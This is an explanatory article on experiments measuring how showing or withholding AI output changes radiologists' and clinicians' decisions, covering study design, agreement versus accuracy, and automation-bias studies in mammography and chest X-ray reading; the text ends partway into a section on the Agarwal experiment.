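# Experiments that show or withhold AI output from radiologists and clinicians

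## What it means to show or withhold AI output

Many hospitals and screening programmes now use software that analyses medical images or patient records and passes its results to a doctor, who in most cases makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, looks at an X-ray with the software's marks on the screen and then writes the report she thinks is right. Because doctors may or may not act on the output, the software's accuracy alone does not determine whether patients benefit.

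To measure how AI output changes clinicians' decisions, researchers have clinicians make some decisions with it and comparable decisions without it. Some of these experiments are reader studies, in which clinicians interpret stored cases whose correct answers other people have already determined. Others are trials on patients in current care. Some researchers conclude from these experiments that doctors accept AI's mistakes, some that doctors combine its output badly with their own judgement, and some that access to AI improves care. They disagree partly because they chose to measure different things.

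### Three tasks

Screening mammography is an X-ray examination of the breasts, offered to women whether or not they have symptoms. The radiologist decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes what radiologists saw from a program called Transpara in MASAI, a trial in the Swedish screening programme. The program gives the whole examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations get each score. It also marks suspicious calcifications (small deposits of calcium) and soft-tissue lesions, and scores each mark. The radiologists in MASAI saw marks only on examinations that scored 8 or more, because the researchers worried that marks on all the others would disturb the reading and lead to false alarms. In a closely related version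 tested in a German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, any region that scores 60 or more out of 100 gives the whole examination a score of 10.

A radiologist checks a chest X-ray for many findings, such as fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or a broken rib, and reports on each, often in degrees such as "possible" or "likely". Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave their readers a probability for each finding. The software in *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* instead suggested labels and drew boxes around suspicious regions. A probability of 0.55 shows the reader that a finding is only slightly more likely than not, whereas a labeled box looks much the same whether the model's estimate was 0.55 or 0.95.

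Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and it can kill quickly. Software checks the patient's record (pulse, temperature, blood tests) as new entries arrive and alerts a nurse or doctor when its estimate of the risk crosses a threshold. The clinician then decides whether to examine the patient, order more tests or start antibiotics. Because there is no image to read at a fixed time, an alert may change when somebody looks at the patient as well as what they conclude.

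In a reader study, "access to AI" usually changes only what is on the screen, but in other studies it can also change how many radiologists read each examination. In MASAI, one radiologist read examinations that the AI scored 1 to 9 and two read those it scored 10, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every examination without AI. Any difference between the groups therefore reflects the combined effect of the display and the change in staffing.

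### Why agreement does not reveal influence

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 chest X-rays with the AI's answers in view, and her answer matches the AI's on 88 of them. She may be copying, or she could have matched it that often without looking at its answers, because two competent readers of the same image usually agree. Raees and Papangelis (2026) raise this objection to agreement rates in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice.

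One way around the problem is to ask for an answer first, then show the AI's answer and allow a revision, as 20 of the 22 experiments in that review did. This method shows whether people change their answers, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that it reveals nothing about reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) requires, as a formal assumption, that the researcher know what the person would have predicted before seeing the AI's recommendation.

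In a clinic, the reader's unaided first answer is often unknown. If the AI output is on the screen when the image opens, there is no unaided answer. Even having radiologists read each examination first without the AI marks and then with them may not supply one. The MASAI radiologists followed this routine, but Lång and colleagues report that they could see the overall risk score throughout.

An arm in which the AI is randomly withheld (an arm is one of the groups that an experiment compares) shows, on average, what aided readers would have done without the AI, which no single aided reading can show. Because chance decides which readings go ahead without the AI, the two sets of readings have, on average, cases of the same difficulty and readers of the same skill. If unaided readers match the AI's hidden answers on 76 cases in 100, then 76 of the 88 matches above would be expected without access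 to the AI, and access accounts for a net 12.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use this reasoning to estimate how often people accept advice in experiments where separate groups worked with and without AI. For each case, they take the share of unaided people who disagreed with the AI, which is the most disagreement the advice could remove, and calculate what fraction of it is gone in the aided group. In the radiologist's example, disagreement falls from 24 cases in 100 to 12, so the estimate is one half. Because the estimate is an average, it cannot identify which readings changed, and if some readers moved toward the AI while others moved away, it shows only the net change.

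The calculation also requires the AI's answer on the cases where readers did not see it. Some studies run the software in both arms and hide its output in one. In sepsis research, the hidden output is a silent alert, which the software records but does not show to staff. Other studies, such as MASAI, run the software only in the aided arm. Comparing MASAI's two groups can show whether AI-supported reading finds more cancers, but not how often the unaided radiologists would have agreed with the software.

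### The effect of access, and its two outcomes

The quantity that these experiments estimate is the effect of access, a difference between two means:

effect of access = (mean outcome with AI shown) − (mean outcome with AI withheld)

The outcome can be anything researchers record in both arms. Researchers use two of these outcomes to answer quite different questions, and confusing the two causes a lot of trouble.

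The first outcome is movement toward the AI's answer. When readers answer yes or no, this is the increase in the share of readings that match the AI. When they give probabilities, researchers can use the distance |*p* − *a*| between the reader's probability *p* and the AI's probability *a*, where a negative effect means readers moved closer to the AI's answer. The second outcome is movement toward the correct answer, which is the increase in the share of correct readings or, with probabilities, the decrease in the distance |*p* − *y*|, where *y* is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if absent. Agarwal and colleagues record both distances for the same readings.

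In a hypothetical case, a radiologist would put the probability of fluid around the lungs at 0.3 without AI output. The AI displays 0.7, and she settles on 0.5. This halves the gap between her estimate and the AI's, from 0.4 to 0.2. The same shift reduces her error from 0.7 to 0.5 if fluid is present, but increases it from 0.3 to 0.5 if fluid is absent.

Over many cases, the good and bad shifts can cancel out. The table below, also with invented numbers, shows an average reader's results on 100 X-rays, each with a yes-or-no question. The AI is right on 80 and wrong on 20.

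| Invented example | Cases | Correct, AI withheld | Correct, AI shown | Matches AI, AI withheld | Matches AI, AI shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 80 | 68 | 74 | 68 | 74 |
| AI wrong | 20 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| All cases | 100 | 80 | 80 | 76 | 88 |

Without seeing the AI's answers, the reader disagrees with them on 24 cases. The AI is right on 12 of these and she is right on the other 12. When she sees the answers, she switches to the AI's on half of each kind, so she gains six correct answers and loses six. Her agreement with the AI rises by 12 percentage points, but her accuracy stays the same because the overall effect on accuracy is the average of the effects on the two kinds of case, weighted by the number of each.

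A researcher who measured only agreement would report a strong influence, while one who measured only accuracy would report no effect. Accuracy would also stay the same if a reader ignored the AI, and that reader might do better by giving its output more weight. The reader in the table already gives it plenty of weight, but she lacks a way to tell which disagreements to concede. If she could always tell, she would be right on 92 cases, because she and the AI are both wrong on only 8. Even though her overall accuracy is unchanged, individual patients are affected, because she now correctly reads six X-rays she would have misread and misreads six others she would have read correctly.

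### Scoring a reading

Researchers score each reading against a reference standard, which is the answer they take to be correct. The quality of that standard varies a great deal between the three tasks.

For breast cancer, the most reliable standard is a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of tissue. But a screening programme takes biopsies only from women it has recalled. A cancer that everyone missed is found later, if at all, often as an interval cancer, which is a breast cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, also count cancers that appear within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. A trial that relies on this standard therefore takes years to produce a result.

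Most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues point out that only imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged. They had five experienced chest radiologists give a probability for each finding, and counted the finding as present if the average exceeded 0.5. A reader's answer therefore counts as correct when it agrees with the experts, and a reader who spots something the panel missed is marked wrong.

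Sepsis is even harder to measure. Doctors diagnose it from a combination of signs and test results, and an alert may have prompted those tests. The recorded diagnosis can then depend on whether staff saw the alert, which makes it a poor outcome measure. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting events such as deaths, or by measuring the hours until a patient receives antibiotics.

Researchers compare readings with the standard and report two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that the reader calls negative. They report both because the simplest score, the share of correct readings, is nearly useless for rare diseases. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer (an invented figure), a radiologist who recalls nobody is right 99.5% of the time, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

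Sensitivity and specificity both depend on how readily a reader says yes. Marks on the screen might make a radiologist more inclined to recall everyone, which would raise sensitivity and lower specificity without making her better at telling the sick from the healthy. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on how readily the reader says yes. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold for saying yes moves. The area under it equals the probability that a reader or model rates a random diseased case above a random disease-free one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a reader rates two diseased cases 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones 0.5 and 0.1. The diseased case has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

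The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images, recommends both kinds of measure. The main analysis it recommends uses a summary of the curve, reported with sensitivity and specificity. It calls for calculating those two from explicit decisions, such as "recall" or "no recall", rather than from the ratings. Patients are told the decision but not the rating behind it.

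### What chance can decide

The most obvious design randomises the readers, so some radiologists get the AI and others don't. But radiologists differ widely in skill, so with a dozen in each group, one unusually good reader can produce a gap that has nothing to do with AI. Larger groups would solve this, but radiologists' time is expensive. For that reason, Agarwal and colleagues call a comparison purely between readers impractical unless the effect is very large.

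Randomising cases within each reader avoids the problem. Every radiologist reads some cases with AI and different cases without it, so she is compared with herself. The order of the two conditions can also affect the results, because people speed up as they get used to an unfamiliar screen and perform worse as they tire. If the unaided cases always come first, the effects of practice and fatigue can't be separated from the effect of the AI, so researchers can randomise the order too.

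A closer comparison has each radiologist read the same case with and without AI output, but the radiologist may remember the case from the first reading. Researchers usually guard against this with a washout, a gap of weeks between the two readings that is meant to let the radiologist forget the first. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, but the length varies between studies. Agarwal and colleagues used a minimum of two weeks in one part of their experiment, and *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* used six.

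A washout period protects against readers remembering the cases, but not against the effects of session order. In that mammography study, all four readers read every case first without AI and then with it, so any benefit from practice would be counted as a benefit of AI. A crossover design avoids this by randomly choosing half the cases to be read without AI in the first session and with it in the second, and reversing the order for the other half. Any effect specific to one session then cancels out when the aided and unaided readings are compared.

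Some researchers show the AI's output right after the unaided reading. This suits software that doctors will use for a second look, but it gives the aided reading extra time and a second chance. The six radiologists in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* read chest X-rays in this sequence, and according to the study's description, the analysis did not control for repeated exposure or reading order. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, notes that another design, in which help arrives only on the second review, also combines access to AI with repeat exposure. The FDA also worries that readers who know help is coming may leave doubtful findings out of their first answer, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is. It suggests withholding the AI on a random share of cases and telling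 readers this only after they have given their unaided answer.

Trials in current care can randomise patients. In MASAI, the image archive randomly assigned each woman's examination to one of two groups after the radiographer had taken the images. Patients do not differ systematically between groups formed this way, but the same sixteen radiologists read examinations from both. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read, and knew which group it was. Having the same radiologists read for both groups could distort the result in either direction. Radiologists who learn from the AI's marks may read better when they later work without them, which would shrink the measured effect. Radiologists who have come to rely on the marks may search less carefully when they are missing, which would inflate it.

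Contact between the trial groups is a more serious problem on a hospital ward, where one nurse may look after several patients. An alert about one patient can make the whole team more watchful with the next. Researchers who study sepsis alerts can therefore randomise whole wards or hospitals, or the date on which each ward switches its alerts on. Staff who rotate between wards still carry their habits with them, but they change wards less often than they move between beds. But patients on one ward share staff and routines, so a trial that randomises 20 wards with 10,000 patients in total yields much less information than one that randomises 10,000 patients individually, and a few unusual wards in one group can skew the comparison.

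## The view that readers follow AI into its errors

Many researchers worry that a radiologist who would have been right on her own will repeat the software's mistake after seeing its output. This is usually called automation bias, which means giving AI output more weight than it deserves. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), an article on a radiology news site, distinguishes errors of omission, in which the reader passes a mammogram with a cancer as normal, from errors of commission, in which she reads a normal mammogram as malignant.

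A reader who gives good software the weight it deserves will still follow it into some of its mistakes, as she would a good colleague, so following it into an error does not by itself prove the bias. The experiments below can show, however, that the output changed her answer and that the change did harm in these cases.

### Cancers without a mark

The worry is older than today's AI. Mammography readers used to work with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that put prompts on areas of the image that might show cancer. In a British trial, 50 readers interpreted 180 cases with and without prompts from a program called R2 ImageChecker, and the prompts made no significant difference to their average sensitivity or specificity. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined how readers did on cancers that the program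 missed. The trial contained only about 16 of those, so the researchers assembled a new set of 60 cases. Thirty had cancer, and the program had missed 20 of these cancers, putting prompts only in the wrong area on 11 and no prompts on the other nine.

Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with prompts and recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers with prompts in the trial. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, but this result was so low that they recruited 19 other readers to read the same cases without prompts, in case the cancers were hard to see. The cancers were hard to see, but the second group still recalled 68% of them.

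| Correct decisions in Alberdi and colleagues | Cases | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 46% | 21% |
| Normal, with marks | 12 | 87% | 92% |
| Normal, no marks | 18 | 88% | 94% |

The largest gap is on the cancers without marks. However, readers were not randomly assigned to see the prompts, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The prompted readers also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers and somewhat better on normal cases, as one would expect if they were more reluctant to recall anyone. If the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers measures this general reluctance, subtracting it leaves 16 of the 25 points on the unmarked cancers, but only 4 of the 13 on the wrongly marked ones. The correction is crude,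 since the nine-point gap could itself be due to chance, but it suggests that the prompts worsened readers' performance mainly when the program marked nothing at all.

Experienced readers who reviewed the films knowing where each cancer was thought six of the cancers may have been invisible. With those six excluded, readers without prompts still recalled more of the unmarked cancers (54%) than readers with prompts (33%).

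A missing mark could matter so much because ImageChecker marked most normal mammograms too, so a mammogram without any marks stood out. In each of the trial's sets of 60 cases, the unmarked mammograms had included one or two cancers and between six and eleven normal cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked mammograms were cancers. The readers had sensibly learned that an unmarked mammogram was probably normal, and they applied this rule to a set designed to make it fail. Few seem to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five found the prompts more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the absence of marks could be rational.

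They propose two ways this might happen. A reader who sees no marks may stop searching early and never look at the cancer. Or she may see something odd, notice that the program left it unmarked, and decide it is harmless. In the second case she is using the program to judge what she has found, although its makers designed it only to point out what she might overlook.

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed the 50-reader trial, grouping readers by ability and cancers by difficulty. According to *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, a review of AI in radiology, prompts were associated with a 1.6-point rise in sensitivity among the 44 weaker readers on the 45 easier cancers, and a 14.5-point fall among the six best readers on the 15 harder ones. So a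 trial with no average effect may have included a small gain for most readers and a large loss for the best. However, the 14.5-point estimate comes from only six readers and 15 cancers, with an interval of 3.4 to 25.7 points, and the researchers used the same data to choose the cutoffs for these groups.

### Wrong categories and no unaided reading

CAD prompts only mark places, but newer software can suggest a conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when that conclusion is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories in BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings and guiding the patient's next steps. A "purported" AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

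The least experienced radiologists, with an average of 2.8 years in practice, chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the middle group, with 5.4 years, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. The most experienced, with 15.2 years, scored 82.3% and 45.5%.

A fall of 60 percentage points is startling, and it is easy to take it for the harm that wrong advice does. But nobody read these mammograms without advice, so the gap mixes up three things. Write *A* for readers' accuracy with advice and *U* for the accuracy that the same readers would have had on the same cases without it. Then:

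*A*(right) − *A*(wrong) = [*A*(right) − *U*(right)] + [*U*(wrong) − *A*(wrong)] + [*U*(right) − *U*(wrong)]

The first bracket is the benefit of right advice, the second is the harm of wrong advice, and the third is the difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues measured only the left-hand side. If the inexperienced group would have scored 60% on both sets unaided (an invented figure), then right advice raised its score by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. If the group would have scored 70% unaided on the set with right advice and 30% on the set with wrong advice, then right advice raised its score by about 10 points, wrong advice lowered it by about 10, and the remaining 40 came from the difference in difficulty.

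Researchers can remove the third bracket, on average, by randomly choosing for each reader which cases carry the wrong advice. In their abstract, Dratsch and colleagues don't mention doing this or explain how they chose the 12 mammograms with wrong advice. It would be natural to pick mammograms on which a wrong category looks plausible, but readers tend to get those wrong even without bad advice.

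The study does have better evidence of influence than the headline gap. When the suggested category was too high, the researchers scored how far each reader's answers leaned in the same direction. The average score was 4.0 for the inexperienced readers, 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. A radiologist who simply found a mammogram difficult could err in either direction, so a lean toward the suggestion is some sign that it influenced her.

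It is less clear that experience protects readers from wrong advice. The three groups were almost equally accurate with right advice and far apart with wrong advice, but difficult mammograms separate experts from beginners even without software. The most experienced group also had only five members, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

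Dratsch and colleagues worry that radiologists who come to rely on an AI system may stop engaging critically with its results, according to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*. Their experiment cannot test this because it covered 50 mammograms, not months of daily use.

### Sixty mammograms, read twice

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included the missing unaided reading. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial program from Lunit that scores suspicious regions out of 100. In this study, the program displayed every region that scored 10 or more. A camera tracked the readers' eyes in both rounds.

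The researchers chose the cases according to whether the program was right. Of the 40 cases with cancer, the program had flagged 26 and missed 14. It had also wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 cases without cancer. Pathology or three years of follow-up established whether each case had cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the program had missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, so the typical reader found five or six of them instead of ten. This is the most direct evidence so far for errors of omission, in which readers miss what the AI missed, because the same people read the same images both times.

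Median specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 healthy women whom the program had wrongly flagged. This is evidence against the view that readers simply copy the program, since copying should have produced more false alarms.

A case in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests one explanation. On a normal mammogram, the program displayed three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read it without the AI, and only two did with it. This counts as a false-positive AI result in the study because the program marked a healthy woman's mammogram. But a radiologist who was already uneasy about the image may well have taken a score of 35 out of 100 as reassurance, in which case she was following AI output that was roughly right.

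Because the order was fixed, another possible explanation is that readers grew more reluctant to recall women. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, which are the study's two main results. Practice with the cases cannot easily explain why readers found fewer cancers in the second round, because practice normally makes readers better. Readers had plenty of room to recall fewer women, since in the first round the typical reader wanted to recall 11 of these 14 healthy women, a rate far too high for a screening service. If readers had only become more reluctant, they should also have missed more of the 26 cancers that the program flagged correctly, unless the program's marks counteracted the reluctance.

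Taib and colleagues also looked for an effect on readers' eye movements. On cancers that the program had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. On normal cases that it had wrongly flagged, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers found no change where the AI was right, and that they interpreted the shorter fixations as a sign of "a quicker, more superficial review".

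These differences are statistically significant but very small. The median reading without marks took 25 seconds, and over that time the drop in the fixation rate amounts to less than one fixation. That alone seems unlikely to make a reader miss four or five more cancers out of 14. Either the lost fixation was often the one that would have landed on the cancer, or readers did look at many of these cancers and dismissed them because the program had not marked them. Alberdi and colleagues raised the second possibility in 2004. The fixation rate can't distinguish between the two because it doesn't show where readers looked.

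Choosing cases by AI error was reasonable, because a random sample of 60 mammograms would probably have contained no cancers that the program missed. But the results can only show how much damage an AI error does when it occurs, not how often errors occur. The program missed 35% of the cancers in this set because the researchers deliberately included cancers it had missed. The selection also leaves out most of the benefit of unmarked mammograms. If readers relax when they see no marks, healthy women should have fewer false recalls, but the set contained only six healthy women without marks.

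Taib and colleagues call for software makers to set thresholds so that the program misses as few cancers as possible, arguing that readers can dismiss false marks. They add that this should not mean more marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These goals conflict, because a given program usually has to mark more to miss less. The CAD experiments also hint that the more mammograms a program marks, the safer an unmarked one looks to readers, and the harder it may be for them to find a cancer in it.

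Hall quotes a more practical concern from Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial about the study. Radiologists used to good software may not notice when an update to it, or to the mammography machine, makes the software perform worse. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of local cases. The readers in the study had little experience with AI, so it is unclear whether long use would make them more or less wary.

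### Chest X-rays with advice made wrong on purpose

Researchers working with chest X-rays have mostly invented the AI's advice, which lets them decide where it is wrong. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and showed each of them eight cases online, with a short clinical history and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong, and these were chosen at random for each participant, so the same X-ray had right advice for some and wrong advice for others. This removes a problem in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, where the cases with wrong advice may also have been harder.

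Radiologists were 40% more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were 38% more accurate. The scoring probably overstates their accuracy with wrong advice. Physicians could accept the suggested diagnosis or reject it and propose another, and the researchers counted any rejection of a wrong suggestion as correct, even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong.

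Human experts wrote all the advice, but some physicians were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, "Dr. S. Johnson". Radiologists rated the same advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as often. So a radiologist who says she distrusts AI may be no better protected from its errors than one who trusts it. "Automation bias" may also be the wrong name for this effect, since wrong advice did as much damage when physicians thought it came from a colleague.

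Gaube and colleagues classed 28% of the radiologists as susceptible because they erred in both cases that came with wrong advice. Another 28% rejected the wrong advice both times. With only two such cases per radiologist, these figures don't establish that there are two distinct types. If every radiologist had an even chance of accepting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both. The figures for the other physicians, 42% and 17%, are also close to what a single shared error rate would produce. None of the measured traits, such as years of experience or attitude to AI, significantly predicted who was susceptible, so the experiment is little help to hospitals that hope to screen out gullible readers.

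The effect of the advice varied by X-ray. Physicians did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice on two cases in which the disease lay where physicians often overlook it, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs.

Everyone in that experiment received advice, so it cannot separate the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) included unaided readings. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided for each whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" on each image, supposedly from a different AI program each session. One of the researchers had written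 all the results and made 12 of the 90 wrong, labelling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. The researchers dropped one radiologist who had guessed that the study was about his or her own behaviour.

On the four mislabelled cancers, the remaining five radiologists failed to ask for a scan 2.7% of the time without AI and 20.7% to 33.0% of the time with it, depending on how the result appeared. On the eight mislabelled healthy patients, they asked for an unnecessary scan 51.4% of the time without AI and 80.5% to 86.0% of the time with it. They were also more accurate with AI when its results were right.

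As in Taib and colleagues' study, the unaided session always came first, but the pattern here is harder to explain by session order. Readers who had grown more reluctant to order scans would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. These readers missed more cancers and also raised more false alarms, with both kinds of error going in the direction of the label. The only reasonable explanation seems to be that they followed the label in some way.

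How much the readers followed the AI is far less certain. Five readers and four mislabelled cancers yield only 20 readings per session, and the percentages are estimates from a statistical model. Bernstein and colleagues also tried to mislabel cases that radiologists would probably get right unaided. They argue that radiologists are harder to mislead on such cases, so the effect should be larger in practice. But it could also be smaller, because readers who miss 2.7% of a group of cancers can get much worse but hardly any better, and a hospital's AI will not make its errors on hand-picked cases. The radiologists also knew that their mistakes would not harm any patient.

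*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states. The clinicians read written cases of patients in acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Each clinician judged two cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, a biased model might base its answer on low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with any of the three diagnoses.

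Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. Because the unaided cases came first, practice or fatigue could have affected both changes, but it should not have affected the 14-point difference between them. The loss was about four times the gain, so at these rates, showing clinicians the AI's predictions improves their overall accuracy only if fewer than about one in five predictions are biased.

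### Explanations, boxes and records

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would follow bad advice less often if they could see what it was based on. About half of the clinicians were given an image highlighting what the model had relied on. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with these explanations and 11.3 points without them, a difference that chance could easily produce. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly pointed to irrelevant features such as the patient's bones. Apparently many clinicians accepted the model's answer even though they saw, or could have seen, that it relied on irrelevant features.

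Other researchers reused Gaube's eight X-rays with 220 physicians, who looked at each image before the advice appeared. The supposed AI drew a box around the abnormality for some physicians and showed others a typical example of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes were correct on 92.8% of cases and those shown examples on 85.3%. When it was wrong, both groups were correct on only about a quarter of cases. The boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, so their value depends on how often the advice is right.

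Bernstein and colleagues had a more hopeful result. Radiologists missed 33.0% of the cancers that the supposed AI mislabelled "Normal", but only 20.7% when it also drew boxes on the X-rays it called abnormal. The mislabelled cancers had no boxes, so the researchers suggest that boxes on the other images saved effort and left radiologists more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, and the radiologists had by then seen every X-ray three times, which seems at least as good an explanation.

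In one session of the same experiment, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would not be kept. The false alarm rate for the mislabelled healthy patients was 86.0% when the result would stay on file and 80.5% when it would not. Bernstein and colleagues think that radiologists are less willing to contradict the AI when there is a record of the disagreement, perhaps because they fear a lawsuit. The gap is weak evidence, since it amounts to only about two readings out of 40. Still, it complicates the popular remedy, recommended by Dratsch, of making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions, because accountable radiologists may decide that agreeing with the AI is safest.

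The wider literature offers no clear remedy. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of such experiments, includes 13 studies of whether explanations change clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. The form of the explanation probably accounts for some of the disagreement. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to read radiology cases with no help or with one of three kinds of text from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning worked best, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary on the site HealthManagement. A list of several possible diagnoses, the format physicians normally use themselves, made them more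 likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### The reply from a second eye-tracking study

A year before Taib's results appeared, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) also tracked radiologists' eye movements, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, and reached a conclusion much more favorable to AI. Twelve screening radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without a commercial AI program. Their average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, although chance could explain either change. Reading time hardly changed.

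With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, compared with 11.1% without AI) and looked longer at the cancers themselves (5.4 seconds, compared with 4.4). Gommers and colleagues describe this as a more efficient search. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers adds that low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move quickly through normal cases, while high scores made them look again. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, another HealthManagement summary, reports results by risk category that fit this account, with a trend toward higher sensitivity on the mammograms that the program rated most suspicious and toward higher specificity on those it rated least suspicious.

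The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, radiologists searched a little less where the program had marked nothing. Gommers and colleagues did not build their set around the program's errors, so their average consists mostly of cases in which this habit helps. In the set used by Taib and colleagues, a quarter of the cases were cancers in which it does not. Average AUC can rise while sensitivity falls on the few cancers that the program misses, and a reader who searches less of the unmarked breast will sometimes miss them too.

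Gommers acknowledges that relying on wrong output could lead to missed cancers, but considers the risk relatively low because several studies have found AI as accurate as radiologists at reading mammograms. Equal accuracy does not by itself show that the risk is low, because two readers who each miss one cancer in ten can still catch all of them together, provided that they miss different ones and neither defers to the other. In Taib's study the median reader, working alone, found ten of the 14 cancers that the program had missed. A second reader is valuable for catching such cancers, but the same readers lost nearly half of those detections when the program's output was on the screen.

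## An experiment that varied both AI predictions and clinical history

Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with or without a real model's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the model had not seen. They did not select the X-rays for the model's errors, whereas most of the experiments above used cases that the AI got wrong or advice that the researchers made up to be wrong. They conclude that radiologists use AI output, but combine it so badly with what they already know that they become no more accurate.

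### Four versions of the same task

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read the records of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system in four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the clinical history, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, and all three together. The history consisted of the referring doctor's note, measurements such as temperature and pulse, and laboratory results. Some notes described symptoms and suspected diagnoses, while others contained only the word "Trauma".

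Clinical history is useful because the same shadow on an X-ray can have several causes. An opacity, a patch that looks whiter than healthy lung, may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is a likely cause. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. The AI was CheXpert, a Stanford model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and it used only the image. The researchers told the radiologists this, showed them 50 sample X-rays with the AI's predictions, and required them to answer comprehension questions correctly before starting.

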